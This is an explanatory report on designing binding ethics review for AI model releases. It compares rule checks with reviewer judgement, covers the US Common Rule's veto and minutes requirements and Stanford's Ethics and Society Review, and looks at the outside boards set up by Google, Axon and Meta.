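# Binding ethics review of AI model releases: who decides, what is recorded and what can be enforced

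## What a release review decides and what makes it binding

A release decision is a company's decision to make an AI model available to some or all users outside the company, with or without conditions. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta usually make this decision after testing the model for dangerous abilities. In an ethics review, people also judge whether the release is acceptable given its likely harms and benefits, including harms that no rule covers.

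The precedent for binding ethics review is research on human beings. A research ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board, or IRB) has to approve a drug trial before a hospital can start it. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) points out that AI research often falls outside the remit of IRBs because they evaluate harm to the subjects of a study and not harm to society. An ethics review of model releases therefore needs its own design, which has to specify who the reviewers are, what they examine, what they record and what happens when they refuse approval.

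### From the end of training to release

An imaginary company finishes training a general-purpose model in March and hopes to sell access to it in May. Testers measure what the model can do, such as find flaws in software or help an amateur with a biological weapon. They then compare the results with criteria the company set beforehand. This comparison is a rule check, which a program could carry out. Many of the criteria are capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards under the company's safety framework (its published policy for severe risks).

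If the model crosses the threshold for hacking, engineers add filters and identity checks, and testers evaluate it again to measure the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with these safeguards in place. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) traces this cycle of evaluation and mitigation to older safety standards, under which companies hold a product back until the risk is acceptable. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for a safety margin because tests may miss some of the model's capabilities and users may get round the safeguards, but companies often leave this margin out.

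The testers write a report, and somebody turns it into a recommendation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company 75 percent for its go/no-go protocol. Under this protocol, product or research teams review the residual risk, with a multidisciplinary group where needed. A leadership team then asks for more testing, requires more safeguards or approves the release. The company lost marks because its framework has too little detail on who decides and when.

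Approval usually comes with conditions. Our company might open the model to a few hundred customers first, or let the public use it only through the company's own servers. After the launch, staff watch for misuse and can tighten the conditions or withdraw the model. They can't do this if the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), because nobody can recall the copies.

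A review can come in at nearly any point on this route. Reviewers who arrive before the tests can demand a test that nobody had planned, for example of whether the model ranks job applicants differently according to their names. Reviewers who see only the finished report depend on what the testers chose to measure. A review just before the decision can still stop the launch, but by then the company has set a launch date and has customers waiting. There is also a case for reviewing again after the launch. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argue that some researchers now treat ethics approval as a box-ticking exercise, and that review before research begins should be complemented by a later review.

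Even a strict release review in May would miss earlier use by the company's own staff, who may have had the model since March. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and outsiders know far less about how they make that decision than about how they decide on public releases.

### Advisory review, binding review and the veto

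Suppose the reviewers conclude that the model should not be released. If the review is advisory, the chief executive may release it anyway. A binding refusal stops the release unless a named procedure overturns it.

A binding review can still be subject to an override, which is the power of another person or body to reverse the reviewers' decision. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) suggests a contract under which the company's board of directors can override the ethics board by matching its voting majority. If two thirds of the reviewers voted to refuse a release, two thirds of the directors would have to vote to allow it. Unlike with advice, the directors have to act as a body to set the decision aside, and their votes are recorded.

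A veto lets its holder stop a release but not order one. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) proposes an ethics body with a veto, which would have 30 days to approve a deployment, require modifications or refuse it. A body that can refuse a release can nearly always obtain modifications by bargaining, even if its charter doesn't mention them.

None of this can be seen later without a decision record, which is a dated account of what the reviewers saw, what they decided, how they voted and why. Without one, an outsider cannot tell whether the directors overrode a refusal or the reviewers never refused. The EU code requires developers to give their reasons for going ahead in a report on the model, and some developers also write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in a particular setting. But a safety case is the developer's argument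 for release, so it does not record reviewers' votes against it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* also warns that a safety case may create a false sense of safety where the risks are ill-defined or unknown.

### Five design questions for an ethics board

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of a company ethics board into five questions: what its responsibilities are, what legal structure it has, who its members are, how it makes decisions and what resources it has. They focused on large-scale risks to life, but the questions apply to any release review.

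An ethics board could have one or several responsibilities, such as advising the directors, overseeing releases and publications, supporting risk assessments, reviewing the company's risk management, interpreting its ethics principles or serving as a contact for whistleblowers. But if other teams come to rely on the board's risk assessment, they may do their own less thoroughly, which is dangerous when the board has time only for a quick check.

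The main choice of legal structure is between a board inside the company and a separate legal entity that works under contract. An internal board gets information easily and knows how the company works, but management can disband it, and its members have little protection when they push for something unwelcome. An outside board is more independent and could serve several companies, but it learns things late. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept an outside board because it would limit their freedom.

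The directors can appoint the first members or set up a formation committee to choose them, and a bad choice can make the whole board collapse, as happened at Google. If the board then picks its own successors, the company has less chance to steer it over time. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* recommends allowing removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, never for the substance of a decision. It also recommends including technical, ethical and legal expertise, and people from groups that bear the harms. Most of the boards it covers had between 10 and 20 members, and none of the outside ones seemed to require full-time work. People who meet a few times a year can review a release policy, but they will struggle with a test report of several hundred pages that arrives ten days before a launch.

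Voting and quorum rules affect what a board can decide. On a board of ten, a decision needs six votes if the rule requires a majority of all members, but only four if it requires a majority of those present and seven attend. A quorum or majority set too high can leave the board unable to adopt anything, which biases it towards inaction. In a release review, a missing quorum blocks the model if the company needs explicit approval, but allows its release if silence counts as consent. The power to call a meeting also matters, because a board that meets only at the company's request cannot respond to an emergency.

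Finally, the board's resources include money, information and outside expertise. Direct funding gives the company leverage over the board, so the paper favors something like Meta's arrangement for its Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram content and is funded through a trust that Meta pays into several years ahead. Access to information is a harder problem because a company may withhold facts, delay them or bury them in long documents, on purpose or not. The paper suggests that the board gather some information itself, especially through a few trusted employees, and cross-check several sources. Outside experts can help a board that is short of time or knowledge. But the paper sees little added value in the board commissioning an audit if the company is open to one anyway, because the company would order it directly and the board would only be double-checking, possibly at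 high cost.

### Where the force comes from

A review can be binding through company policy, a charter or contract, control over something the developers need, or law. Different people can enforce it in each case.

Company policy is the easiest way to make a review binding. The chief executive and directors enforce it but can also rewrite it, so it binds staff far more than leadership. If a company breaks its own policy, outsiders can embarrass it and employees can resign, which hurts the company when skilled staff are hard to replace.

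A contract gives an outside board only a limited legal claim. Schuett and colleagues note that the board still could not force the company to follow its decisions, and that the worst legal consequence would be liability for breach. By their account, the only ethics board with binding powers in 2023 was Meta's Oversight Board, which reviewed posts, not models. Company law offers a stronger claim, because if a power is written into the charter or attached to a special class of shares, the holder can typically get a court to uphold the power itself. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds shares of this kind, but they let it fill seats on the board of directors and give it no direct say over a release.

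Whoever controls something the developers need can enforce a review without a court. The best-documented example is funding, where the funder enforces the rule by withholding money. *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers in participating programmes at Stanford cannot receive their grant until they have completed a review of their project's risks to society. The grant depends on completing the review, which is a lower bar than winning approval. Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts* explains that the review is tied to funding because many AI projects never need an IRB, but they all need funding. The European Union did something similar on a larger scale in its Horizon 2020 research programme, where every proposal in line for funding went through an ethics procedure,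 according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*.

A company with billions in revenue does not depend on grants, so a release review would need another means of enforcement. One option is computing power, since a launch needs servers and whoever allocates them could require the reviewers' signature first. Another is release credentials, the keys and permissions needed to publish the weights or switch on public access. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* proposes something similar for public repositories, which would use access controls to enforce the licence on each model or dataset. Such controls are only as independent as the person who administers them. If that person reports to the executive who wants to launch, the executive can have new credentials issued the same day.

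Law is the only source of binding authority that the company cannot amend, and regulators and courts can enforce it. The United States has little law on this point. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to models with advanced hacking abilities before other trusted partners get them. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. A commentary in Just Security argues that the president could not have imposed a permit scheme without a statute, and that the courts would have blocked an attempt.

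The government could still restrict releases. That same month, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI limited the first rollout of its GPT-5.6 models to organizations the government had vetted (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described a "chaotic" federal ban on foreigners using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a model already on the market. The administration finalized its testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Judged by its effect, this is the strongest power over releases described so far. It is a poor form of review, however, because the criteria are unpublished, so developers cannot look them up and outsiders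 cannot check decisions against them.

### Combining rule checks with judgement

A release can pass or fail the rule check, and reviewers can approve or reject it. What happens in each of the four cases depends on how the company combines the two results.

| Rule check | Reviewers | (a) Rules alone decide | (b) Reviewers may waive a failed rule | (c) Reviewers may only add a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
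| Pass | Yes | Release | Release | Release |
| Pass | No | Release | Release | Stop |
| Fail | Yes | Stop | Release | Stop |
| Fail | No | Stop | Stop | Stop |

Under (a), two combinations lead to release, and the reviewers' answer has no effect on the outcome. Under (b), three do, so a company could truthfully announce that it had added an ethics board with real power even though it had made releases easier than before. The review makes release harder only under (c), where the reviewers hold a veto on top of the rules and just one combination leads to release. If reviewers may both waive a failed rule and refuse a model that passed, their answer settles every case, and the rule check is only advice to them.

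Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the rule check wrongly passes 10 percent of the models that should not be released, the reviewers wrongly approve 20 percent of them, and the two kinds of error are independent. Then 10 percent of these models are released under (a), 28 percent under (b) and 2 percent under (c). But (c) also stops more of the models that deserve release. If the same error rates apply to those models, (c) wrongly stops 28 percent of them and (b) only 2 percent.

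It is optimistic to assume that the two checks are independent. Reviewers who read the same test report as the program will miss whatever the tests missed, so the second check adds little unless they also look at other evidence.

In practice, the two are harder to separate than they appear in the table. Some developers don't release a model that crosses a threshold. Others, including Anthropic and OpenAI, require stronger safeguards instead. Somebody then has to decide whether those safeguards are good enough, which may take judgement even when the document is worded as a rule. Keeping the two apart depends mostly on what is recorded. If the failed check and the waiver are separate entries, each with a name and a reason, a later reader can see who allowed the release.

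### Catastrophic risk and the wider ethics review

Our imaginary model has now passed its tests for hacking and biological weapons. A recruitment firm wants to use it to sort job applications, but the model marks down people with foreign names. A review of catastrophic risk provides no grounds for objecting to this, but an ethics review does, because it also covers fairness, harm to particular groups and how customers will use the model.

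The large developers' safety frameworks focus on a similar short list of severe risks, notably chemical and biological weapons. This is partly because some other harms are harder to measure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that discrimination and rights violations are hard to estimate clearly, and that there is no accepted method for combining them with other risks into one overall verdict. A rule check relies on comparing numbers, so it tends to leave out harms that haven't been quantified.

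Public documentation also covers them less than it used to. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders, on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, unequal performance between groups and environmental cost. Scores ranged from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result). The developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and the outsiders' evaluations 2.64. This gap somewhat overstates the difference, since anyone who publishes a study of bias has by definition evaluated bias. The decline within the developers' reports is harder to discount. Their average score for environmental costs fell from 2.0 in the second quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. Bias reporting also declined, though it improved in that last quarter, in a sample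 of only 11 models.

These scores measure only what companies published, and a company may test more than it publishes. Reuel and colleagues' ten interviews with developers suggest that low priority at least partly explains the scores. One interviewee at a for-profit developer called bias something "we downplay" in the current political climate. The scores also leave out effects that depend on how people use a model, such as growing inequality, so even full marks would not address everything an ethics review covers.

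The procedures at OpenAI and Anthropic rest on frameworks for severe risks. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, which is a strong power, but a company can have a committee able to stop a model over biological weapons and still have nobody able to stop a model that sorts job applications. The same for-profit interviewee said that social-impact evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

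## Research ethics committees: a legal veto with required minutes

In the United States, the Common Rule, part 46 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (45 CFR 46), requires ethics review of research on human beings that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issues the text, *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), which specifies even what an institutional review board's minutes must contain. Parts of the rule may change soon. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to the plan, reports that HHS has given notice of a looser version, including a new definition of undue influence on vulnerable subjects.

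### Who sits on a board and what it can decide

A board has at least five members. At least one works mainly in science, at least one works mainly outside it, and at least one has no connection with the institution, personally or through close family. One person can meet the last two requirements, so a lawful board might consist of four employees and a retired schoolteacher, provided they know enough between them. A member with a conflict of interest in a study may supply information about it but can't take part in the review. The board can invite specialists, who don't vote.

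A board can approve a study at a full meeting only if more than half its members are present, including someone from outside science. More than half of those present must vote for the study, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. On a board of five, a meeting of three members can approve a study with two votes. If four attend and split evenly, the study can't start.

Under §46.109, the board can approve a study, require changes before approving it, or disapprove it. If it disapproves, it must give written reasons and let the investigator respond. It reviews most of the riskier studies again at least once a year, until only data analysis or routine clinical follow-up remains. If investigators break the board's conditions, or subjects suffer unexpected serious harm, the board can suspend or end its approval.

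The chair, or an experienced member the chair picks, can approve low-risk research alone, but only a full meeting can reject it. HHS decides which kinds of study qualify for this faster review and must re-examine the list at least every eight years.

### Officials may refuse but may not approve

Under §46.112, officials of the institution may reject a study that the board has approved, for instance because it costs too much, but they may not approve a study that the board has not approved. The board therefore has a veto that even a university president can't lawfully override, though it can't make the institution run a study.

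The head of a federal department, who is outside the institution, can waive the rule for a particular study or class of studies under §46.101(i). The department normally has to notify HHS's research-protection office in advance and publish the waiver with a justification, so anyone can see who waived the rule and why.

The law enforces the veto by placing conditions on research funding. An agency may support covered research only if the institution has promised the agency in writing that it will comply with the rules and has certified that a board approved each study before the study started.

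### What the minutes have to show

Section 46.115 sets the minimum contents of the minutes. The right-hand column of this table adds a possible equivalent for an AI release.

| Minutes under §46.115 | Equivalent for a model release |
|---|---|
| Attendance | Reviewers present, and anyone who stood aside because of a conflict |
| Actions taken | Release, conditional release or refusal, with the exact model version |
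| Votes for, against and abstaining | The same count |
| Basis for requiring changes or disapproving | The reason for each extra safeguard, or for the refusal |
| Summary of disputed issues and how the board resolved them | For example, whether the hacking tests were hard enough, and what settled the argument |

The institution also keeps the proposal, any scientific evaluations, progress reports, reports of injuries, correspondence with investigators and a list of committee members that shows which of them work for the institution. It holds these records for at least three years, or for at least three years after the study ends if the study went ahead. Federal officials can inspect and copy them, but the public has no such right under this section.

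This is close to a full decision record, but the minutes have to give reasons only for changes and refusals, not for a plain approval. That may be tolerable for a drug trial, since the board has to find that the study meets a fixed list of criteria before approving it. For a model release it would be a bad omission, because if the model later does harm, people will first want to know why the reviewers approved it. A company copying the rule should add the reasons for approval, and should count the three years from the date it withdraws the model from use, since harm may surface long after the launch.

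### Why most model releases fall outside the rule

The Common Rule probably wouldn't cover the imaginary company's plan to launch its model in May. Putting a product on sale isn't research under the rule, which defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. Testing the model on a set of questions is closer to research, but it has no human subject, meaning a living person about whom the investigator obtains information. The company also uses its own money rather than federal funding. Personal information in the training data may make no difference, because secondary research on identifiable information is exempt if the information is publicly available.

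The Common Rule could cover some of the testing. If a federal agency paid for a study of whether amateurs do better at laboratory tasks with a chatbot's help, a board would review the study to protect the amateurs. It would not consider whether the finished model might help somebody make a weapon, because under §46.111(a)(2) boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. So even if Congress extended the Common Rule to every AI developer, it would not create an ethics review of releases.

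*International scope of biomedical research ethics review* (2024) surveyed 22 countries and found that only the United States prohibits committees from considering the implications of research for society. Eight countries require committees to consider them, and 13 leave the choice to the committee. A committee can therefore hold a legal veto and also consider wider harms.

American organizations that wanted broader review have had to build their own. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) lists ethics bodies outside the IRB framework at Microsoft Research, Google DeepMind and Stanford University. Of these, Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) has published the most about its results.

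### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year of the Ethics and Society Review, in which a Stanford institute that funds AI research withheld grants until researchers had completed the review. Applicants wrote a statement, often about a page long, on the risks their project posed to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and on what they would do about them. The institute chose the proposals it wanted to fund on scientific merit and sent them to an interdisciplinary faculty panel. Two panel members read each proposal and scored their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel met to discuss the proposals that raised the most concern. The panel then either cleared each project or asked its researchers to respond to the panel's concerns.

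At the end, the panel made a recommendation, which could be to refuse the money. The recommendation was advisory because the institute had insisted on keeping the final decision.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in that year. It sent back all six of the large ones and ten of the 35 small ones, three of them more than once. At least one panelist had wanted to veto several, but the panel eventually supported every proposal, so nobody knows whether the institute would have accepted a refusal.

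The exchanges varied in quality. Researchers on one large project planned to build AI tutors that would keep students engaged over the long term. The panel pointed out that such a system might learn to concentrate on the students who were easiest to keep and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. The researchers promised to work with experts on educational equity, to test the tutor with diverse groups and to design it for classrooms with a teacher present. Another team wanted to detect stress at work, a technology that employers could use for surveillance. In its first statement, the team said little more than that it took privacy seriously. Its second covered data protection but not what would happen once a company sold the product. The panel settled for a promise to explain the privacy features in every paper, which would not stop an employer from buying a version without them.

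Bernstein and colleagues also coded the paperwork and found that in 26 of the 35 small projects, the panelists raised an ethical issue that the researchers had not mentioned. This is better evidence than the survey that followed, because it rests on documents rather than on grantees' memories, which gratitude or annoyance could bias. It shows that the panel added to the researchers' own thinking, but it does not show whether the additions mattered.

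The survey went to the lead researchers of the 35 small projects, and people from 23 projects answered. Of the respondents, 58 percent said the review had influenced their project's design, including 67 percent of those whose proposals the panel had sent back. All respondents were willing to go through the review again, but 37 percent of those who had passed straight through would do so only if they had to. Only four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a concrete part of their project that they had changed. Another six were at an early stage and expected the review to affect their work.

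It is unclear how much of this the review caused. Bernstein and colleagues had no comparison group or measurement from before the review, and they acknowledge that some researchers had applied to the programme because it included the review. Twelve projects did not respond, and the survey left out the six large grants, where the panel had pushed hardest. With so few responses, sampling error alone means the 58 percent could be anywhere from roughly 37 to 77 percent. A more basic limitation is that the survey recorded only opinions about the process. Finding out whether the projects did less harm would require a different study that followed them for years.

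Most researchers thought the ESR should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal, though several wanted this only after a documented attempt to fix the problem. One medical researcher was unsure how much authority it should have, because an IRB that passed too many harmful studies would be in real trouble and the ESR would not. The same objection applies to an ethics board at an AI company, whose members could refuse or approve a launch without answering to anyone for the result.

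By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed over 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, from more than 250 researchers, according to a letter from the ESR team and colleagues to the National Science Foundation (Stanford HAI, 2024). Bias came up in 80 percent of the projects, deliberate misuse in 61 percent and worsening inequality in 60 percent. Where no feasible safeguard is enough, the ESR tells the funder that the benefits do not outweigh the risks. The letter does not report how often this has happened and includes no new survey, so the evidence on the ESR's effects still comes from its first year.

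It does describe a case in which researchers building a tool to predict whether new chemicals are toxic realized, while filling in the ESR's template, that somebody could use it to find poisons. They consulted officials, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate and went back to the ESR for more help. This led the ESR to develop a framework for misuse of AI in biomedicine. Checking the project against existing rules could not have caught the problem, because there was no adequate rule.

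A review like this takes a lot of faculty time. Bernstein and colleagues estimated that initial triage by staff or junior researchers could halve the number of proposals that reach the faculty panel. The European Union's Horizon 2020 programme used a similar process. Applicants filled in a checklist, staff often screened out the simple cases, and two or more outside experts examined the rest, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*.

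### How consistently committees decide

If two committees would decide differently about the same study, its approval depends partly on which one reviews it. Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016), in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, tested whether committees in Britain were consistent. They had designed a trial comparing two common practices, stopping or continuing premature babies' milk feeds during a blood transfusion. Babies would take part unless their parents opted out. With help from the Health Research Authority, which coordinates the committees, they sent the same application to 12 committees whose members did not know that the others were reviewing it.

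Three committees rejected the trial because they considered its opt-out consent invalid, while nine approved it. The experiment probably exaggerates the practical effect of this disagreement, because the researchers had decided to defend the opt-out whatever the committees said. An ordinary applicant could have offered a consent form and carried on. The committees were also volunteers; only 27 of the 88 that the authority asked had agreed to take part.

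The result still shows why a developer should not be free to try one reviewer after another until one approves. If the researchers had picked one of these 12 committees at random and, after a refusal, picked another, the chance of both refusing would have been only 1 in 22 (3/12 × 2/11).

The committees' reasons differed more than their verdicts. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analysed the minutes from this experiment and from two exercises in which English committees knowingly reviewed the same past application. They calculated what share of each committee's concerns had been raised by more than half of the committees. The average share was 32% for the trial with premature babies, 23% for a trial of Chinese herbal medicine and 35% for a study of sleeping boxes for infants.

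The score is crude because it gives a remark about typing errors the same weight as one about side effects. In the two exercises, the committees also could not question the researchers, who might have cleared up some of the concerns. But the committees' verdicts differed in these exercises too. Six of 15 committees gave the herbal medicine trial an unfavourable opinion, and five of 20 did so for the sleeping boxes. The others gave provisional opinions.

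For anyone designing a decision record, the most useful finding is that minutes can fail to explain a decision. Every committee in the herbal medicine exercise kept minutes, but Trace and Kolstoe could not tell from them why some committees refused the trial when others only asked for changes. In the sleeping-box exercise, the committees used a standard template, but they often wrote that there were no issues under a heading and then listed an issue of that kind among the reasons for their decision. Required headings evidently don't produce clear reasons, so someone has to check before the meeting ends that the record explains the vote.

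### How much delay they cause

In the experiment with premature babies, the median time from a committee's meeting to its final decision was 14 working days, with a range of 4 to 33. The authority's method doesn't count the time applicants spend preparing their answers, so the actual wait can be longer. Most applicants have answers to prepare, since committees gave an immediate favourable opinion to only 26 to 33 percent of applications in the 2012 and 2013 data in *Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval?*.

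Much longer delays come from repeating the review at every participating hospital or university. *IRB challenges in multisite studies* cites an estimate of six to eight months for one national study. In a survey for *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India*, only 21 percent of researchers and 31 percent of committee members wanted to keep separate reviews at all sites. Since January 2020, the Common Rule has required most American studies across several institutions to use a single board. An AI company with one board would avoid the repetition, so a fairer comparison is two or three weeks plus the time to answer questions. Although short for a medical trial, that is a long delay for a company that expects a competitor to launch next week.

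### Box-ticking and self-protection

Ethics review can become bureaucratic even without a regulator. Stanford's review was only a year old and not subject to federal regulation when one engineer described the last round of questions as "busy work" that was never going to change the research. Dawson and colleagues make a similar complaint about box-ticking in research ethics generally.

Another complaint is that a board protects the institution first. The Common Rule leaves room for this, since a five-member board needs only one outsider. At Stanford, 73 percent of survey respondents agreed that the review had made public criticism of their project less likely. One engineer's team spent two hours thinking up bad uses of its technology because it did not want to look foolish in front of the panel. Fear of embarrassment can produce useful work, but it is a poor guide to harms that would never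 make the news or that fall on people nobody listens to.

Defenders answer the charge of inconsistency by describing a dilemma. *Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?* compares ethics review with criminal sentencing and argues that people who regularly make complex moral decisions can either follow an algorithm, which is consistent but leaves out many things that matter morally, or use discretion, which takes those things into account but produces inconsistent decisions. Choosing between a rule check and an ethics review involves the same dilemma. On the charge of box-ticking, *Preparing ethical review systems for emergencies* argues that review can prompt people to state the values behind their decisions, and that committees should be willing to test whether they add anything.

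Discretion is easier to defend in a committee's verdicts than in how it records its reasons. Reasonable people can disagree about opt-out consent, and a fixed rule would only hide that disagreement. But a committee that refuses an application should still explain why in its minutes, because otherwise the applicant can't correct the problem and the next committee can't learn from the decision.

### What a company could copy

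A company could adopt most of this procedure in a few pages of policy. The most valuable part is §46.112. Under a company version, executives could cancel a release that the reviewers had approved but couldn't approve one that the reviewers hadn't. The quorum, the exclusion of members with a conflict of interest, the written reasons, the right of reply and the yearly review need little adaptation. However, new uses of a model can appear within weeks, and suspension works only while the company controls access to the model. The fast route would suit minor updates, as long as the product team doesn't decide what counts as minor.

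The legal force of these rules is harder for a company to copy, because it can rewrite its own policy, whereas a university can't change §46.112. Federal officials can demand an IRB's records, but a company decides who sees its minutes, even if they are kept on a signed electronic ledger that nobody can alter. The outside member is also in a weaker position if the company can end the appointment after a vote it dislikes. A university that ignores its board risks losing federal funding, but no funder requires a developer to certify its board's approval.

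Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies might require product teams to finish ethics review before receiving something else the company grants, such as permission to hire interns or permanent staff. Like release credentials, this would bind the team but not the executives, who control hiring and often want the launch themselves.

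## Outside boards at Google, Axon and Meta

The Common Rule requires only one outsider on a research ethics committee, whereas Google, Axon and Meta each set up a whole board of outsiders. Google closed its board nine days after announcing it, most members of Axon's board resigned after about three years, and Meta's Oversight Board has taken cases since October 2020. Only Meta's board can bind the company, and the three histories only partly support the idea that binding power makes a board last.

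### Google's advisory council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Its eight members included a behavioral economist, a philosopher, a former diplomat and several AI researchers. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) wrote that the council would consider some of the most complex questions under Google's AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. It was to meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a report on the discussions.

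The dispute was about who sat on the council. Google employees published an open letter calling for the removal of Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, over views they called "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" (Fortune, 2019). By 1 April almost a thousand Google staff, academics and other technology figures had signed a letter against the council's makeup, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). Critics also objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. On 4 April Google added a note to its announcement, saying that the council "can't function as we wanted" and that Google was ending it. The first meeting, planned for April, apparently never took place.

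The council could have decided very little. In its one-paragraph mandate, Google (2019) asked for "a diverse set of perspectives to inform our work". Members might have shaped their own agenda, since Walker said Google wanted to see "what agenda they want to set" (ITPro, *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI*). But the mandate gave them no vote on products, no right to see test results and no way to stop a launch. Google could have sold a facial recognition service even if they had advised against it. Google would also have published the only planned record of their discussions.

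### Axon's ethics board

Axon makes Taser stun weapons and body cameras for police. Its AI ethics board was also advisory, but it affected what the company sold. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits the board with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and with the withdrawal of a tool that collected data from social media.

In the spring of 2022 the board considered a narrow pilot in which police would use Taser-armed drones only where a drone might spare an officer from firing a gun. The board voted 8–4 to recommend against the pilot. The board knew that Axon could go ahead anyway, so it also specified the controls that a responsible pilot would need. It had also begun a public report on the proposal and its deliberations.

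On 2 June, soon after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a very different plan, which was to station armed drones in schools and other public places and activate them in response to AI-powered surveillance. The board had warned the company for years against real-time, persistent surveillance. Before the announcement, members pleaded with Axon to pull back. Barry Friedman, who chaired the board, told The Markup (2023) that he had begged Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, not to go public without consulting the board, "as our operating principles required".

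MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) carried an Associated Press interview in which Smith defended the announcement, arguing that the drones might save lives and that the idea belonged in the public conversation about school safety. Nine members resigned on 6 June, and Axon halted the project at about the same time. Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) quotes a company statement that the announcement was meant to start a conversation. That explanation doesn't answer the members' complaint, because Axon had committed to consulting them.

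Schuett and colleagues put the board's size at 11 members, Fortune (2022) at 12 and Government Fleet at 13. The board voted 8–4 against the pilot, so it must have had at least 12. Nine members resigned, so at least one of them had not voted against the pilot. That member, at least, resigned over the new plan or the way Axon had bypassed the board.

In late 2022 Axon announced a replacement, the Ethics & Equity Advisory Council. According to Schuett and colleagues, the new council comments on the ethics and racial fairness of only some of Axon's products. Axon also stayed in the drone business after the pause. The Markup reported in 2023 that the company had bought a maker of military drones.

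### How Meta's Oversight Board decides a case

Meta's board reviews decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Its charter (Oversight Board, 2023) lets it order Meta to allow or remove a post, or to uphold or reverse a designation such as a label for graphic violence. The board can also interpret Meta's content policies, request information and give advice. It has no powers beyond those the charter expressly lists.

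A user who has lost an appeal inside Meta can take the case to the board, and Meta can refer cases itself. The bylaws published by the Oversight Board (2025) set these time limits:

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal after Meta's final decision | The user | 15 days |
| Choose which cases to hear | A committee of the board | 90 days, or longer in exceptional circumstances |
| Decide the case | A panel of five, whose draft goes to the whole board | A target of 90 days |
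| Carry out the ruling | Meta | 7 days |
| Answer any recommendations publicly | Meta | 60 days |

A standard case can therefore take more than six months from Meta's decision to compliance. In an urgent case, the panel decides within 30 days, without a vote of the full board. Meanwhile, Meta's decision on the post stands. This delay is tolerable because Meta can restore or delete a post at any time. A release board that followed the same order would start its review after the launch, when it might be too late to recall the model.

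The board publishes its reasons whether it upholds or overturns Meta's decision, whereas the Common Rule requires no reasons for a plain approval. Every panelist has to vote, and the published decision includes any dissenting views. Readers can judge the arguments, but they can't follow how an individual member votes over time because the panelists' names are kept secret for their safety. The rule on drafting decisions doesn't call for a vote count either.

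Meta also controls some of the evidence, because it can decline the board's requests for information it considers unnecessary, technically unfeasible, legally privileged or too sensitive. The Oversight Board admits in its five-year report, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like".

### The exception for illegal acts

The board's rulings bind Meta unless carrying them out could violate the law. Under the bylaws, Meta can declare a case ineligible before it begins if the post is unlawful in a country connected with it and a ruling to allow the post could lead to criminal liability or government action against Meta or the board. Meta must tell the board which criterion applies and why. If the board later orders Meta to restore a post or leave it up, Meta's lawyers check the order and can block access to the post where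 the law requires it.

In both situations Meta is the first to judge what the law requires of it. A company could interpret such a clause too broadly, but this would matter less if a release board could only veto releases. The law often forbids a company to publish something but very rarely requires it to release a model, so a veto would seldom be illegal.

The charter contains no other override. Meta's directors have no procedure for voting down a ruling, whereas the contract that Schuett and colleagues propose would give directors one. Meta also cannot amend the charter without the agreement of most of the Oversight Board and most of the individual trustees.

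### The trust and its money

Meta pays into an irrevocable trust, which funds a company that contracts with the board's members and employs its staff. Meta can't take back money it has already paid if it dislikes a ruling. The trustees may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision about content.

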